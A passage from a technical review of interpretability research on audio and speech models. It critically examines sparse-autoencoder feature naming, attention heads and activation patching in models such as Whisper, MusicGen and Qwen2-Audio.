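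Automatic naming matters because dictionaries are large. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (Singh, Cherep and Maes, 2025) trains SAEs on MusicGen, a music-generation model, and estimates the listening time for a dictionary of 65,536 features. Even if only 1% of the features are active, playing ten 10-second examples of each active feature takes about 18 hours, not counting the time to think of a name.

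### Models that listen

To name each feature, Aparin and colleagues joined the audio from the encoder positions where its activation exceeded 0.1 and cut it into two-second chunks. A captioning model described each chunk, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, merged the captions into one name. This method produced the names "ringing alarms", "birds chirping" and "guitar playing", none of which were labels in the data. But it gave the name "a man is speaking" to a feature for the syllable "ba".

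They attribute this failure to the captioning model, which was trained mostly on music and everyday sounds. The chunks may contribute just as much. If a "ba" lasts 160 milliseconds, it covers eight encoder positions, so a chunk of 100 positions contains about twelve of them spliced together without gaps. A captioning model's training data is unlikely to include anything like that. A vowel feature had a similar problem, because its chunks contained many people each producing an isolated "A", which the captioning model could mistake for a conversation. Alarms and birdsong last longer and stay more recognizable when spliced.

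The low threshold may also bias the names toward speech. Most of the recordings were speech, so weak but frequent activations on speech can outweigh rare, strong ones on other sounds. The mix of recordings may partly explain why names related to speech dominated for both Whisper and HuBERT.

An earlier paper, *AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024), named neurons in models that classify everyday sounds without splicing clips. SALMONN, a language model that accepts audio, described whole clips. Llama 2 then listed what the descriptions had in common for the clips that activated a neuron most, and made a second list for the clips that activated it least. The method deleted any point that appeared in both lists, which removed remarks such as "the sound is clear" that apply to the whole collection. The same step might have removed "a man is speaking" from the description of the "ba" feature, though it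 would not have supplied the right name.

Wu and colleagues first tested their method on output neurons, whose meanings are known because each represents one of 50 sound classes. The best variant, which compared class names with the clip descriptions, correctly named every output neuron in AST, a classifier with all its layers trained on labels. It correctly named only 58% in a version of the model BEATs with only the last layer trained on labels.

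Summaries of neurons in the middle layers can't be checked against a correct answer, so Wu and colleagues rated the free summaries for 120 of these neurons in AST, giving them an average of 3.49 out of 5. Putting sounds into words is evidently hard for people too, as Wu and colleagues did the rating themselves after workers they hired online struggled to describe what a group of clips had in common.

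They also removed all the neurons named after one class and measured how much AST's confidence fell, averaged over the 50 classes.

| Neurons removed from AST | Fall for that class | Fall for other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class appears in the free summary | 10.73 | 6.83 |
| Class is among the three best matches | 7.18 | 7.41 |
| 3,000 neurons at random | 13.52 | 13.48 |

The matching variant had named every output neuron correctly, but it did not find neurons that mattered more for the chosen class. Correct names for output neurons are therefore weak evidence that a method names other neurons correctly. The free summaries did better, but removing the about 2,800 neurons they identified per class still considerably reduced performance on the other classes.

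Newer audio-language models may describe sounds more accurately. In *AR&D*, Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on layers of Qwen2-Audio's language model, not on its audio encoder. An audio-language model captioned four clips per feature, and Llama 3 summarised the captions to name the feature. Experts listened to the clips for 50 of the named features and rated the names 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names of raw coordinates.

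That rating applies to the easier features. Faisal and colleagues named only the 5,000 features whose top clips were most alike according to CLAP, a model that represents sounds and text in the same vector space. They also used CLAP to score the names against reference labels, so any weakness in CLAP affects both steps. The reference labels described sound events, so the test doesn't show whether the method would recognise "ba". For phones, forced alignment is a better remedy.

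Singh and colleagues compared two ways of naming music features. Gemini, Google's multimodal model, named them in its own words, while Essentia, a collection of music classifiers, supplied tags from a fixed vocabulary. Eighty listeners chose the name that best fitted three clips and rated their confidence. Average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for Essentia's tags and 3.19 for Gemini's names. A fixed vocabulary seems safer, but it has no tag for patterns its designers left out.

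### A frame is not a word

Neighbouring frames of sound share much of their input, unlike neighbouring words in a text. Each position in the input to Whisper's first encoder layer draws on 65 milliseconds of audio and shares 45 of them, about 70%, with the next position.

If a phone fills four positions, a list of a feature's ten most active positions may contain only two or three separate sounds. Taking one peak per clip, as Reid did, avoids this. Similarly, a statistical test that treats positions as independent will overstate the evidence, because 1,000 active positions may come from only 250 phones.

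Attention makes it harder to tell which sound a feature responds to. When Aparin and colleagues compared features with brain activity, they found features that correlated with the EEG at almost no delay, although the brain needs time to process a sound. They suggest that a feature may become active only at the end of a sound or word, because the encoder's attention can use audio from before and after each position. If so, a pipeline that keeps only the audio at active positions may discard much of the sound the feature responds to.

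Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, found a clearer example in MuQ, a music model. In a song in B♭ major, one feature is active only on E♭ chords, which are built on the fourth note of the scale. In other major keys, other features do the same for the chord on the fourth note. Nobody can hear the key in a 40-millisecond frame, so someone who heard only the active frames would label the first feature "E♭ chord" and miss that its activity depends on the key.

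Researchers who use whole clips instead have to pool a feature's activations, which means reducing the activations at hundreds of positions to one number per clip. The pooling method can change the name the feature gets. The table shows an invented feature on three ten-second clips of 500 positions each. The non-zero mean averages only the positions where the feature is active.

| Clip | Activations | Maximum | Mean | Non-zero mean |
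|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | One position at 12, 49 at 2 | **12** | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| Door slam | Five positions at 10 | 10 | 0.10 | **10** |
| Engine hum | All 500 positions at 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 |

Ranking clips by the feature's maximum activation puts speech first, ranking by the mean puts the hum first, and ranking by the non-zero mean puts the slam first. A researcher who listened only to the top clip would name the feature differently under each ranking.

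Aparin and colleagues use a feature's maximum activation when they analyse whole recordings, while Singh and colleagues use the mean. A longer clip has more chances to produce a high maximum. *Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear* (2026) partly corrects for this when scoring neurons by subtracting each neuron's maximum on random noise of the same length. The mean has the opposite bias. For the same short laugh, the mean in a ten-second clip is one-fifth of the mean in a two-second clip.

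Faisal and colleagues multiply the mean by coverage, the share of positions where the feature is active. In their test on sound events, names based on this product had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.42 for the mean alone and 0.45 for coverage alone. This is direct evidence that pooling affects the names. But the product favours sounds that last, so it may not be the best choice for speech. For an "m" feature, a clip with faint activity throughout could rank above one with a single clear "m". Their comparison did not include the maximum.

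Rules for discarding features can favour lasting sounds too. Singh and colleagues dropped every feature that was active in more than 25% of tracks or fewer than 1%, and they counted a track if the feature was active at even one position. A feature for a brief but common event, such as a drum hit, could easily exceed the 25% limit. They kept 4,697 of about 1.1 million features across 40 dictionaries, or roughly 0.4%, though many of the others were inactive. The examples they describe include Taiko drums, baroque harpsichord and hardstyle techno. We would expect to find instruments and styles after averaging over whole tracks, so we can learn little from these examples about how MusicGen represents shorter events.

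### Are codecs too dense?

A codec has to preserve enough detail to rebuild the waveform, whereas a speech recogniser can discard whatever doesn't help identify the words. A codec's vectors might therefore represent too many properties at every moment for a sparse code to capture. Aparin and colleagues trained an SAE on the last encoder layer of EnCodec, a widely used codec, and found about as many live features as the vector has dimensions. They concluded that the representation wasn't sparse enough and left EnCodec out of their analysis.

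Aparin and colleagues' training recipe could also explain the result. EnCodec's vectors have 128 numbers, compared with 768 in Whisper small and HuBERT BASE. If they kept their usual average of 50 active features per position, and about 128 features were alive, the average live feature was active on roughly 40% of positions. That is too often for the dictionary to count as sparse, whatever the codec represents. The recipe also had no loss to revive dead features, so some features that EnCodec could have supported may have died early in training. Aparin and colleagues don't report trying other settings for EnCodec.

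In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the codecs EnCodec and WavTokenizer, and on the autoencoder shared by the generators Stable Audio Open and DiffRhythm, which produces continuous vectors instead of tokens. They used about 31 hours of singing and instrumental music, an L1 penalty, and dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 features.

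They then trained linear probes to predict pitch, loudness and timbre from the features, using 66 classes for pitch and 20 each for loudness and timbre. They measured timbre by the spectral centroid, which is the average of a sound's frequencies weighted by energy. The ranges cover different dictionaries.

| Model | Inactive features | Loudness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 55–95% | 56–63% |
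| DiffRhythm autoencoder | 65–98% | 17–49% (range for both models) |
| WavTokenizer | 99.3–99.9% | 17–49% (range for both models) |

Across all three models, accuracy was 75–87% for pitch and 17–46% for timbre. Most of these scores are well above uniform guessing, which would give 1.5% for pitch and 5% for timbre, but some classes are probably much more common than others, so always guessing the most common class would score higher than that. Paek and colleagues take the results as a sign that SAE features align with acoustic properties. But as with the gender probes, a high score doesn't mean that any single feature represents a pitch. They also don't report a probe on the original vectors, so we can't tell whether the SAE made these properties easier to read.

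Paek and colleagues recovered pitch and loudness from EnCodec, but they did not find a sparse code for it. Their sparsest EnCodec dictionary had 16,384 features, and if 95% were inactive, about 820 were active at a time, over six times the 128 numbers being represented. The study therefore doesn't contradict the decision to drop EnCodec, though it seems to at first.

The training setup may again be responsible. In the loss as written in the paper, the L1 penalty applies to the features before a normalisation step, and the decoder uses them after it. The SAE can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking all the features together, without making them any sparser, because the normalisation restores their size. The normalisation also discards the overall strength of the features, which could partly explain the low scores for loudness.

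WavTokenizer's very sparse results are also inconclusive. It represents each moment by one token from a fixed list of a few thousand. If the SAE received the vectors for these tokens, a large dictionary could be sparse by giving each token its own feature, even if the tokens correspond to nothing a person could name. A fairer test of codecs would use the same type of SAE on EnCodec and Whisper, set the number of active features in proportion to the size of the vector, and compare the reconstruction errors.

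Paek and colleagues also used the probes to edit sound. They added a probe's weights for a chosen class, such as the note C5, to the features and decoded the result. In their example, which edits a chord encoded with EnCodec, the chosen property changed while the others stayed largely the same. They don't report measurements of how much the other properties changed, so the example is better evidence that editing is possible than that the properties are isolated.

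MusicGen is another reason to doubt that codecs are the main obstacle. It is a transformer that predicts EnCodec tokens, yet Singh and colleagues found thousands of features in its larger version that passed their filter, and some could change the music. For the 50 most steerable features, ten listeners compared clips generated with a feature turned up, with a random direction of the same size added, and with no change. They chose the clip with the feature turned up as closest to the intended sound in 66 of 100 trials, and each alternative in 17. But in a wider test, scored by CLAP, steering brought the music closer to a feature's own top clips for only 15% to 35% of features, depending on the dictionary.

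### Are people looking for the wrong concepts?

Even a well-trained dictionary will look like a failure if researchers search it for concepts that the model doesn't use. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) studied neurons in a general-purpose audio model and found that English and German shared many of them, as did Spanish, French and Italian. Anger and happiness, both energetic emotions, also shared relatively many. Similarly, Sadov's noise features grouped sirens with crying babies. Someone who searched for a neuron specific to one language or emotion would miss what the languages or emotions have in common.

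Lin and Xia used a known change to the sound, a shift in pitch, to group related features. They took each song at three pitches, one semitone apart, and trained a separate SAE for each pitch. At every moment in a song, all three SAEs had to use the same feature numbers. Feature 12 in the second SAE therefore tends to represent the same thing as feature 12 in the first, one semitone higher. The next feature in the series is the one in the first SAE whose direction is most similar to that of feature 12 in the second. Repeating this step can lead through 12 features and back to the start, from C major to C♯ major and so on. A researcher who can name one feature in the series can then name the rest.

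The resulting names were useful for identifying chords. On a set of pop songs with the chord boundaries given, the rings from MuQ scored 85.3% at identifying the root of the chord, compared with 84.2% for a linear probe trained on labelled chords. When the answer also had to distinguish major from minor, the probe scored higher, at 81.5% to 79.0%.

Lin and Xia expected to find features for the tonic, the home note of a key, but found only the ring for the fourth note. Linear probes could detect the tonic weakly, perhaps by combining information about several chords. If they had searched only for tonic features, the SAE would have seemed to miss the key altogether. The result also depends on the model. MusicFM, the other model they studied, had rings for chords but none for key.

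For speech, the choice of concepts probably also matters, since a dictionary may divide one vowel among hundreds of features. Lin and Xia's method needs a transformation that turns each member of a family into the next. Shifting the pitch of a voice could work for some speaker traits, but no equally simple operation turns every "b" in a recording into a "d".

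## What do attention heads in speech models look at?

How much the sound at a feature's own position can reveal about the feature depends on how far the encoder's attention reaches.

Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. For every position, a head computes weights over the positions it can read, and the weights add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average vectors called values, which are computed from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream. Whisper tiny's encoder has four layers with six heads each.

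### How far the encoder reaches

Reid traced attention through all four layers with gradient-weighted rollout, which keeps a running grid $R$ of how much each position depends on every other:

$$R_{t+1} = R_t + \bar{A}_{t+1} R_t, \qquad \bar{A}_t = \mathbb{E}[\nabla A_t \circ A_t].$$

Here $A_t$ holds the attention weights of layer $t$, and $\nabla A_t$ holds the effect that a small change in each weight would have on the model's output. The symbol $\circ$ multiplies the two grids entry by entry, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the heads. At the start, each position depends only on itself, so after two layers

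$$R_2 = I + \bar{A}_1 + \bar{A}_2 + \bar{A}_2\bar{A}_1.$$

The last term counts indirect routes. If position 290 draws on position 280 with strength 0.4 in the first layer, and position 300 draws on position 290 with strength 0.5 in the second, the route from 280 to 300 adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

The gradient matters because a large attention weight can have almost no effect. *Outlier Reduction with Gated Attention for Improved Post-training Quantization* (2024) describes decoder heads in Whisper large that put most of their weight on the transcription marker. The marker's value vector is tiny, so these heads add very little to the residual stream. The gradient for such a weight is also tiny, so the rollout discounts it.

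In Reid's rollout, positions depended mostly on their neighbours until the speech ended, at about position 500 (10 seconds). All later positions, which are padding and make up two thirds of the encoder's input, attended back to the end of the speech. This pattern might help the decoder detect where to stop, but Reid did not test this by changing the padding positions.

She tested the local pattern by preventing each position from attending beyond a set distance. The transcripts come from one clip of the interview show *Hot Ones*.

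| Positions on each side | Seconds | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 750 (original) | 15 | "hot ones. The show where celebrities answer hot questions while feeding even hotter wings" |
| 100 | 2 | Unchanged up to "hot questions", then "what feeding, eating hot wings"; also adds "I am Shana Evans. I'm Join Today" |
| 75 | 1.5 | "The show with celebrities and their hot questions, what feeding, eating hot wings"; also adds "Hi, I'm Shannon, and I'm joined today" |
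| 50 | 1 | "The show where celebrities enter hot questions, what leading, what leading, what are we" |
| 20 | 0.4 | "I'm joined today" |
| 10 | 0.2 | No text |

Reid overstated the result by calling the effect of narrowing the window minimal. At 100 positions, three of the last five words of the original sentence have already changed. The added words are harder to judge, because the show's host is Sean Evans, so they may be a garbled version of something he says in the clip that the original transcript left out. Counting the errors properly would require a human transcript.

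The mask also allows more context than a single window, because information can move one window further in each layer. With 10 positions on each side, four layers can carry it 40 positions, or 0.8 seconds, which is longer than most words. The empty transcript is therefore probably not due to the encoder having too little sound to recognise a word.

The mask may instead have disrupted the padding. With a window of 75, information from the speech can travel at most 300 positions past its end, so about 700 padded positions receive none of it. Masking only the positions within the speech would show whether this matters.

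In reply to a comment from Neel Nanda, Reid said that about four of the six heads in each encoder layer are highly local and can be masked down to 10 positions without harm. One or two per layer are not local, and masking those causes the errors. She gave no figures for individual heads.

The LessWrong user who looked for gender features in Whisper tiny also plotted its attention and found it extremely local in every layer but the last. The plots show only the first head of each layer on one example. In the last layer, that head attends mostly to the early part of the recording, and vertical stripes in the plot show many positions attending to the same few. This head could be one of the long-range heads Reid described, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict.

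Older work on other speech models also found a mixture of attention patterns. *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers* (2020) sorted heads into diagonal heads, which attend to neighbouring positions, vertical heads, which attend to the same places whatever the position, and global heads, which spread their attention evenly. All three types occurred throughout the layers. *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers* (Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues, 2020) found that attention became more diagonal towards the top of the encoder, the reverse of the trend in the Whisper tiny plots. Replacing the upper attention layers with feed-forward layers did not reduce accuracy.

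### Cutting words out of the encoder's output

The decoder reads the encoder's output through cross-attention. Reid tested how closely each word depends on its own stretch of that output by replacing parts of the output with the vectors the encoder produces for padding alone.

Overwriting positions 0 to 50 (the first second) removed "hot ones" from the transcript and left the rest unchanged. Overwriting positions 150 to 175 (3 to 3.5 seconds) produced "The show where celebrities while feeding even hotter wings". Reid describes this as removing "hot questions", but it also removed "answer", so the cut was less precise than she suggests.

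The encoder had processed the whole recording before the swap, so the remaining vectors could have held information about the missing words. Either they didn't, or the decoder didn't use it. The decoder also didn't fill the gap in the sentence, which fits Reid's view that it is only a weak language model.

This is causal evidence that the decoder needs the vectors near a word to transcribe it. It is weaker evidence about how wide a range of positions the decoder uses, since the decoder might draw on many positions for each surviving word and still transcribe it after losing a few. The evidence also comes from two edits to one clip. A stronger test would overwrite short windows in hundreds of aligned recordings and count the words lost inside and outside each window.

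Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025) provide larger-scale evidence in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, although they measured attention and did not intervene on it. Whisper medium has 384 cross-attention heads. For each TIMIT recording, they used each head's attention weights to estimate when each word ended, then selected the head whose estimates best matched the true times. The selected heads had an F1 score of 93.4%, with estimates within 100 milliseconds of the true time counted as correct. The 20 heads selected most often accounted for 72% of the recordings.

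Using the correct answers to choose the best of 384 heads inflates the result. But Yeh and colleagues also chose ten heads per recording without the answers, based on how concentrated their attention weights were, and got an F1 of 94.7% when they fed the decoder its transcript one character at a time. Some cross-attention heads clearly follow the words through the recording, as Reid's test suggests, but most of the 384 were not useful for timing.

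### The heads that Calm-Whisper retrained

Whisper often produces text for recordings that contain no speech. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause among the decoder's self-attention heads, which attend to the transcript so far. They ran Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, which contains 8,732 clips of city sounds, and counted any text as a hallucination. By this strict measure, the model hallucinated on 99.97% of clips. It wrote "so" for 55.2% of them, and 8.5% of the hallucinations were longer than five tokens.

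Masking attention heads by number reduced hallucination most for heads 1, 6 and 11. Only those heads were then trained on 105 hours of non-speech audio, with empty transcripts as the target. The last two columns of the table give word error rates on the two LibriSpeech test sets.

| Change to the decoder | Clips with hallucinated text | "Clean" | "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
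| Mask 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
| Mask 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| Mask 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% | 4.66% |
| Mask 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Mask 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |
| Train 1, 6 and 11, three epochs | 69.79% | 2.16% | 4.08% |
| Train 1, 6 and 11, five epochs | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Train whole decoder, three epochs | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

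Wang and colleagues conclude that 3 of 20 heads account for over 75% of the hallucinations. But the decoder has 20 heads in each of 32 layers, and each of the 3 is a head number masked in every layer, so masking all three removes 96 of 640 heads. Heads that share a number across layers have no special connection, so the 96 are an arbitrary group. Some may be harmless, and some heads outside the group may contribute just as much.

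The paper also describes the 12 head numbers whose masking raised the hallucination rate as robust to noise. But the rate started at 99.97%, with only about three clips free of hallucination, so any increase was tiny and is not evidence that those heads do anything useful.

The effects of masking heads aren't additive either. Masking heads 1 and 11 together left more hallucinations than masking head 1 alone. In *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026) show how this can happen in a speech recogniser built around the language model Llama 3.2. Stopping one head from attending to the speech raised the recogniser's word error rate from about 3.5% to 45–56%. Also stopping a second head, whose output largely cancels the first one's, brought the rate back down to 3.8–7.2%. Removing only one head of such a pair leaves the other's output uncancelled,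 so the rise in errors doesn't measure how much the model needs the removed head's information.

The results show more convincingly that retraining these heads reduces hallucinations than that the heads cause them. After five epochs, hallucinations longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91, and the error rates on speech barely changed. But Wang and colleagues did not retrain three other head numbers for comparison, so the improvement may not depend on which small part of the decoder is trained. They compared it only with training the whole decoder, which seems to have produced a model that writes nothing, since it had almost no hallucinations and got every word of speech wrong.

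LibriSpeech results may also miss some of the harm. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tested several Whisper checkpoints. The one that did best on non-speech audio matched the original model on LibriSpeech but deleted 58% of repeated speech. Wang and colleagues don't report testing Calm-Whisper on repeated speech.

Faults may also lie outside the decoder's self-attention. Glazer and colleagues linked repeated phrases to cross-attention, and Aparin, Popov and colleagues reduced hallucination on non-speech audio by steering the encoder (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026).

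In *A Head-Level Investigative Study of Self-Supervised Backbones for Synthetic Speech Detection*, Mallat, Panariello and colleagues (2026) removed one head at a time from a single layer of WavLM and of Wav2Vec2, on which a linear probe had learned to distinguish real from synthetic speech. They used one sample of recordings to choose which heads to remove and measured the effect on others. Removing the three least helpful of WavLM's 12 heads lowered the equal error rate, at which false alarms and misses are equally common, from 5.66% to 4.92%.

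Every WavLM head tested also carried enough information to identify, with 76–82% accuracy, which of eight systems had generated a recording, yet removing some heads hurt detection and removing others helped. Even removing a head measures only what it contributes to the probe's decision, not to anything WavLM does by itself.

### Is there an induction head for sound?

The best-known type of attention head in text models is the induction head. When a sequence contains A followed by B and A occurs again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads may be the main way language models learn from examples in a prompt, but its causal evidence is strong only for small models. Nanda asked Reid what the equivalent would be in an audio encoder.

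Researchers have since found induction heads that process speech, but in language models. In *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 further trained on a mixture of text tokens and speech tokens from HuBERT. They gave the model a sentence in both text and speech, followed by a new sentence to say aloud.

Each head was scored by how much of its attention went to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. Of the 50 heads that scored highest on speech tokens, 25 were also in the top 50 for text. Removing the top 50 for speech eliminated the model's ability to learn the task from examples, and removing just the 25 that were in the top 50 only for speech did about as much damage. Removing 50 random heads had only a small effect.

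SpiritLM's further training might have created or reshaped these heads. Fedorchenko and Alumäe ruled this out in their own system by freezing the Whisper encoder and the language model. They trained only a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. They used random text to identify the ten strongest induction heads, then blocked those heads' attention to the speech. The ranges below cover three training runs.

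| Language model | Word error rate, intact | Ten induction heads blocked | Ten random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3.3–3.6% | 7.1–8.3% | 3.3–3.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 3.8–4.0% | 23.2–53.5% | 4.0–4.2% |
| Ministral 3 | 3.0–3.4% | 3.9–5.5% | 3.1–3.4% |

The random heads came from the same layers, so the damage is specific to the induction heads. The damage was greatest in Gemma, partly because ten heads are about 5% of its total, compared with 1.5% for Llama and 1.2% for Ministral. The induction heads formed during training on text alone. They seem to use the speech as a rough first copy of the transcript, finding the last written word in the audio and attending to the sound that follows it.

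Neither study looked for induction heads in an audio encoder. The definition doesn't quite fit there, because Whisper's encoder processes all positions at once and has no next token to predict, and a speaker never says a word exactly the same way twice. The closest equivalent might be a head that attends from a word to an earlier occurrence of the same word. A researcher could test for one by playing Whisper a string of nonsense syllables, then the same string in another voice, and measuring whether any head attends from each repeated syllable to its first occurrence. The search could start with the few long-range heads that Reid noticed in each layer.

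## What does activation patching reveal about transcription errors?

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with activations from a second recording, so what it can reveal depends on what that recording contains. Glazer and colleagues used it to study two kinds of error in Whisper large-v3: writing a likely word in place of a similar word that the speaker said, and repeating a phrase over and over. They also tested word substitution in Qwen2-Audio.

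They patch one component at a time, such as an attention block, a feed-forward block or a single head. Its activation on the recording that the model gets wrong, $a^{\text{orig}}$, is mixed with its activation on a reference recording, $a^{\text{ref}}$:

$$\tilde{a} = (1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{orig}} + \alpha\,a^{\text{ref}}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the original activation unchanged, and setting $\alpha = 1$ replaces it with the reference. The formula also allows values above 1, such as $\alpha = 2$, which gives $2a^{\text{ref}} - a^{\text{orig}}$. This overshoots the reference and may be unlike anything the component normally produces. Glazer and colleagues don't give the value they used in either the August 2025 preprint or the version published by the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, so the strength of their interventions is unknown.

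### Choosing the second recording

Researchers who patch a text model usually change one word of a sentence and keep the rest. If both words have the same number of tokens, everything after them still lines up. Speech recordings rarely line up this way. If "lice" fills 19 encoder positions and "rice" fills 21, every later sound comes two positions later in the second recording, and a patch that copies activations position by position mixes the end of one sound with the start of the next. Two natural recordings also differ in loudness, tone of voice and background noise, and the patch copies those differences along with the word.

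Forced alignment can reduce the timing problem. *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (2026) describes swapping the last word between two recordings, using only as many frames as the shorter version contains, counted back from the end of the word. The swap left little out, because in 90 pairs the last word had a median length of 8 frames and the two versions differed by 0.9 frames on average. This experiment swapped audio tokens, not activations, but the alignment problem is the same.

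Another option is to patch at a position where timing doesn't matter. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) asked audio-language models about a speaker's emotion or intonation. In their donor recordings, the same speaker said the same or nearly the same words in a different way. They copied only the activation at the position from which the model generates its answer, which exists in every run regardless of audio length. Finding suitable donors can be difficult. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) required the same speaker and transcript, and found donors for 866 of 1,014 test clips from one collection of emotional speech but only 474 of 1,000 from another.

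Glazer and colleagues generated their test sentences with a text-to-speech model, so they could have made closely matched pairs. For the word errors, they instead used white noise as the reference, which tests something different from a matched pair.

| Reference recording | What a change in the transcribed word would show |
|---|---|
| White noise | The component affects this word, for whatever reason |
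| Silence | The same, but with less foreign activity, since Whisper processes silence after every short recording |
| The same sentence and voice with "rice" for "lice" | The component carries the difference between the two words |
| "Lice" in the same voice after a neutral word | The component carries the influence of the words around "lice" |

White noise contains no information about the word "lice", so if patching with noise corrects the transcript, the right word must come from activations that the patch did not replace. The experiment is therefore closer to ablation than to the swap between "mug" and "bug". It can show that a component contributed to an error, but not what the component contributed.

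### Rice or lice

Each of the 700 test sentences contains an unexpected word that sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the likely word in 153 of them and Qwen2-Audio in 251, with the rest of the transcript correct. Glazer and colleagues then patched components of the encoder and decoder, replacing their activations with those produced by white noise.

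The encoder and decoder counts add up to far more than the total, so an error seems to count as fixed if at least one patch restored the spoken word. The last four rows of the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 153 | 251 |
| Fixed by some patch | 136 (89%) | 176 (70%) |
| Fixed by an encoder patch | 130 (85%) | 171 (68%) |
| Fixed by a decoder patch | 126 (82%) | 147 (59%) |
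| Fixed by either kind | 120 | 142 |
| Fixed only through the encoder | 10 | 29 |
| Fixed only through the decoder | 6 | 5 |
| Not fixed | 17 | 75 |

In Whisper, patches in each half of the model can fix almost the same number of errors. Of the 136 errors that at least one patch could fix, 120 could be fixed by a patch in either half.

A count like this can be high by chance. Whisper's encoder has 32 layers with an attention block and a feed-forward block each, which makes 64 patches per error even before anyone tries single heads. If each patch had an independent 3% chance of tipping the transcript back to the spoken word, at least one would succeed for

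$$1 - 0.97^{64} = 86\%$$

of the errors, about the same as the reported 85%. Real patches are not independent, which would lower the figure. But a 3% chance isn't far-fetched, because the spoken word sounds almost like the written one and is probably a close runner-up.

Glazer and colleagues report no control that would rule this out. They could have patched in random activations of the same size, or chosen the best components on half of the errors and tested them on the other half. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment* includes both kinds of control. It chooses the layer on training clips, then compares the intervention with 20 random ones on new clips. It would also help to know which components fixed the errors, because chance would be a poor explanation if the same few encoder layers fixed most of the 130.

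The other gap concerns the 547 sentences that didn't produce this error. A patch that makes Whisper favour unusual words would fix the transcript when the speaker says "white lice", but ruin it when the speaker really says "white rice". Testing only on errors can't reveal this damage, because the word being tested is already wrong. The risk is real, because Peng and Nuchged found that their own interventions pushed answers towards the chosen class without selectively restoring the right ones.

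### Does the encoder expect certain words?

The counts don't establish that semantic influence "originates in the encoder", although Glazer and colleagues call their result "direct evidence" of this. The model may write "rice" only when the encoder's output leaves the "l" ambiguous and the decoder favours the common phrase. Disturbing either could then bring back "lice". A patch in either half would therefore fix many errors, as happened here, even if the encoder's output didn't depend on which words are likely.

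An earlier experiment on Whisper points to the decoder. In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) used French words that sound the same in the singular and plural. In "les livres" ("the books"), only "les" shows that "livres" needs its final "s". They took 1,000 recordings that all their models transcribed correctly and removed the cue, either by silencing it in the audio or by blanking it out in the text the decoder had already generated.

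Silencing the audio hardly changed Whisper's confidence in the right spelling, but blanking the text lowered it considerably. Silencing the audio did lower the confidence of two speech recognisers that have no decoder and therefore no written text to draw on. So when the right spelling depends on an earlier word, Whisper seems to rely on its own transcript.

These results don't rule out the conclusion about Whisper large-v3. Mohebbi and colleagues tested no version larger than medium, and their probes for singular and plural showed the encoder catching up with the decoder as the model got bigger. Their cue also always came before the word in question. When the cue comes later, the decoder hasn't written it yet, so it can only influence the word through the encoder's output.

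Applying the French procedure to the 153 errors would help distinguish between the explanations. If silencing "white" in the audio while keeping it in the decoder's text made Whisper write "lice", the sound of the context was causing the error. If blanking "white" in the text made Whisper write "lice", the decoder's own transcript was causing it.

Linear probes provide the second piece of evidence for the encoder. Glazer and colleagues synthesised 50 words in each of 11 categories, such as fruits, clothing and countries, and trained probes on the encoder's activations to tell two categories apart. Accuracy rose through the upper half of the encoder and averaged 85.6% in the last layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

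The paper describes the probes inconsistently. The main text gives 66 pairs of categories and the appendix gives 47, but 11 categories make 11 × 10 / 2 = 55 pairs. The appendix also describes activation vectors of 768 numbers, which is the size in Whisper small, while large-v3 has 1,280. It is unclear exactly what the average covers.

Words in one category can also sound alike. Many countries end in "-ia" or "-land", and countries were the easiest category, averaging 91.2%. Shared endings don't fully explain this, since academic subjects also have them ("-ology", "-ics") but averaged only 73.0%. Word length could also help, because the probes use activations averaged over time, and a longer word leaves less padding in the average. A better test would choose words so that those with related meanings don't also sound alike. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (2025) did this with more than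 26,000 English word recordings by one speaker.

Studies of other encoders suggest that such a control could matter a lot. *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (2024) compared words' activations and found that near-homophones were more similar than synonyms in every layer of every model tested. Huo and Dunbar (2026) object in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* that comparing whole vectors can hide information held in a few directions.

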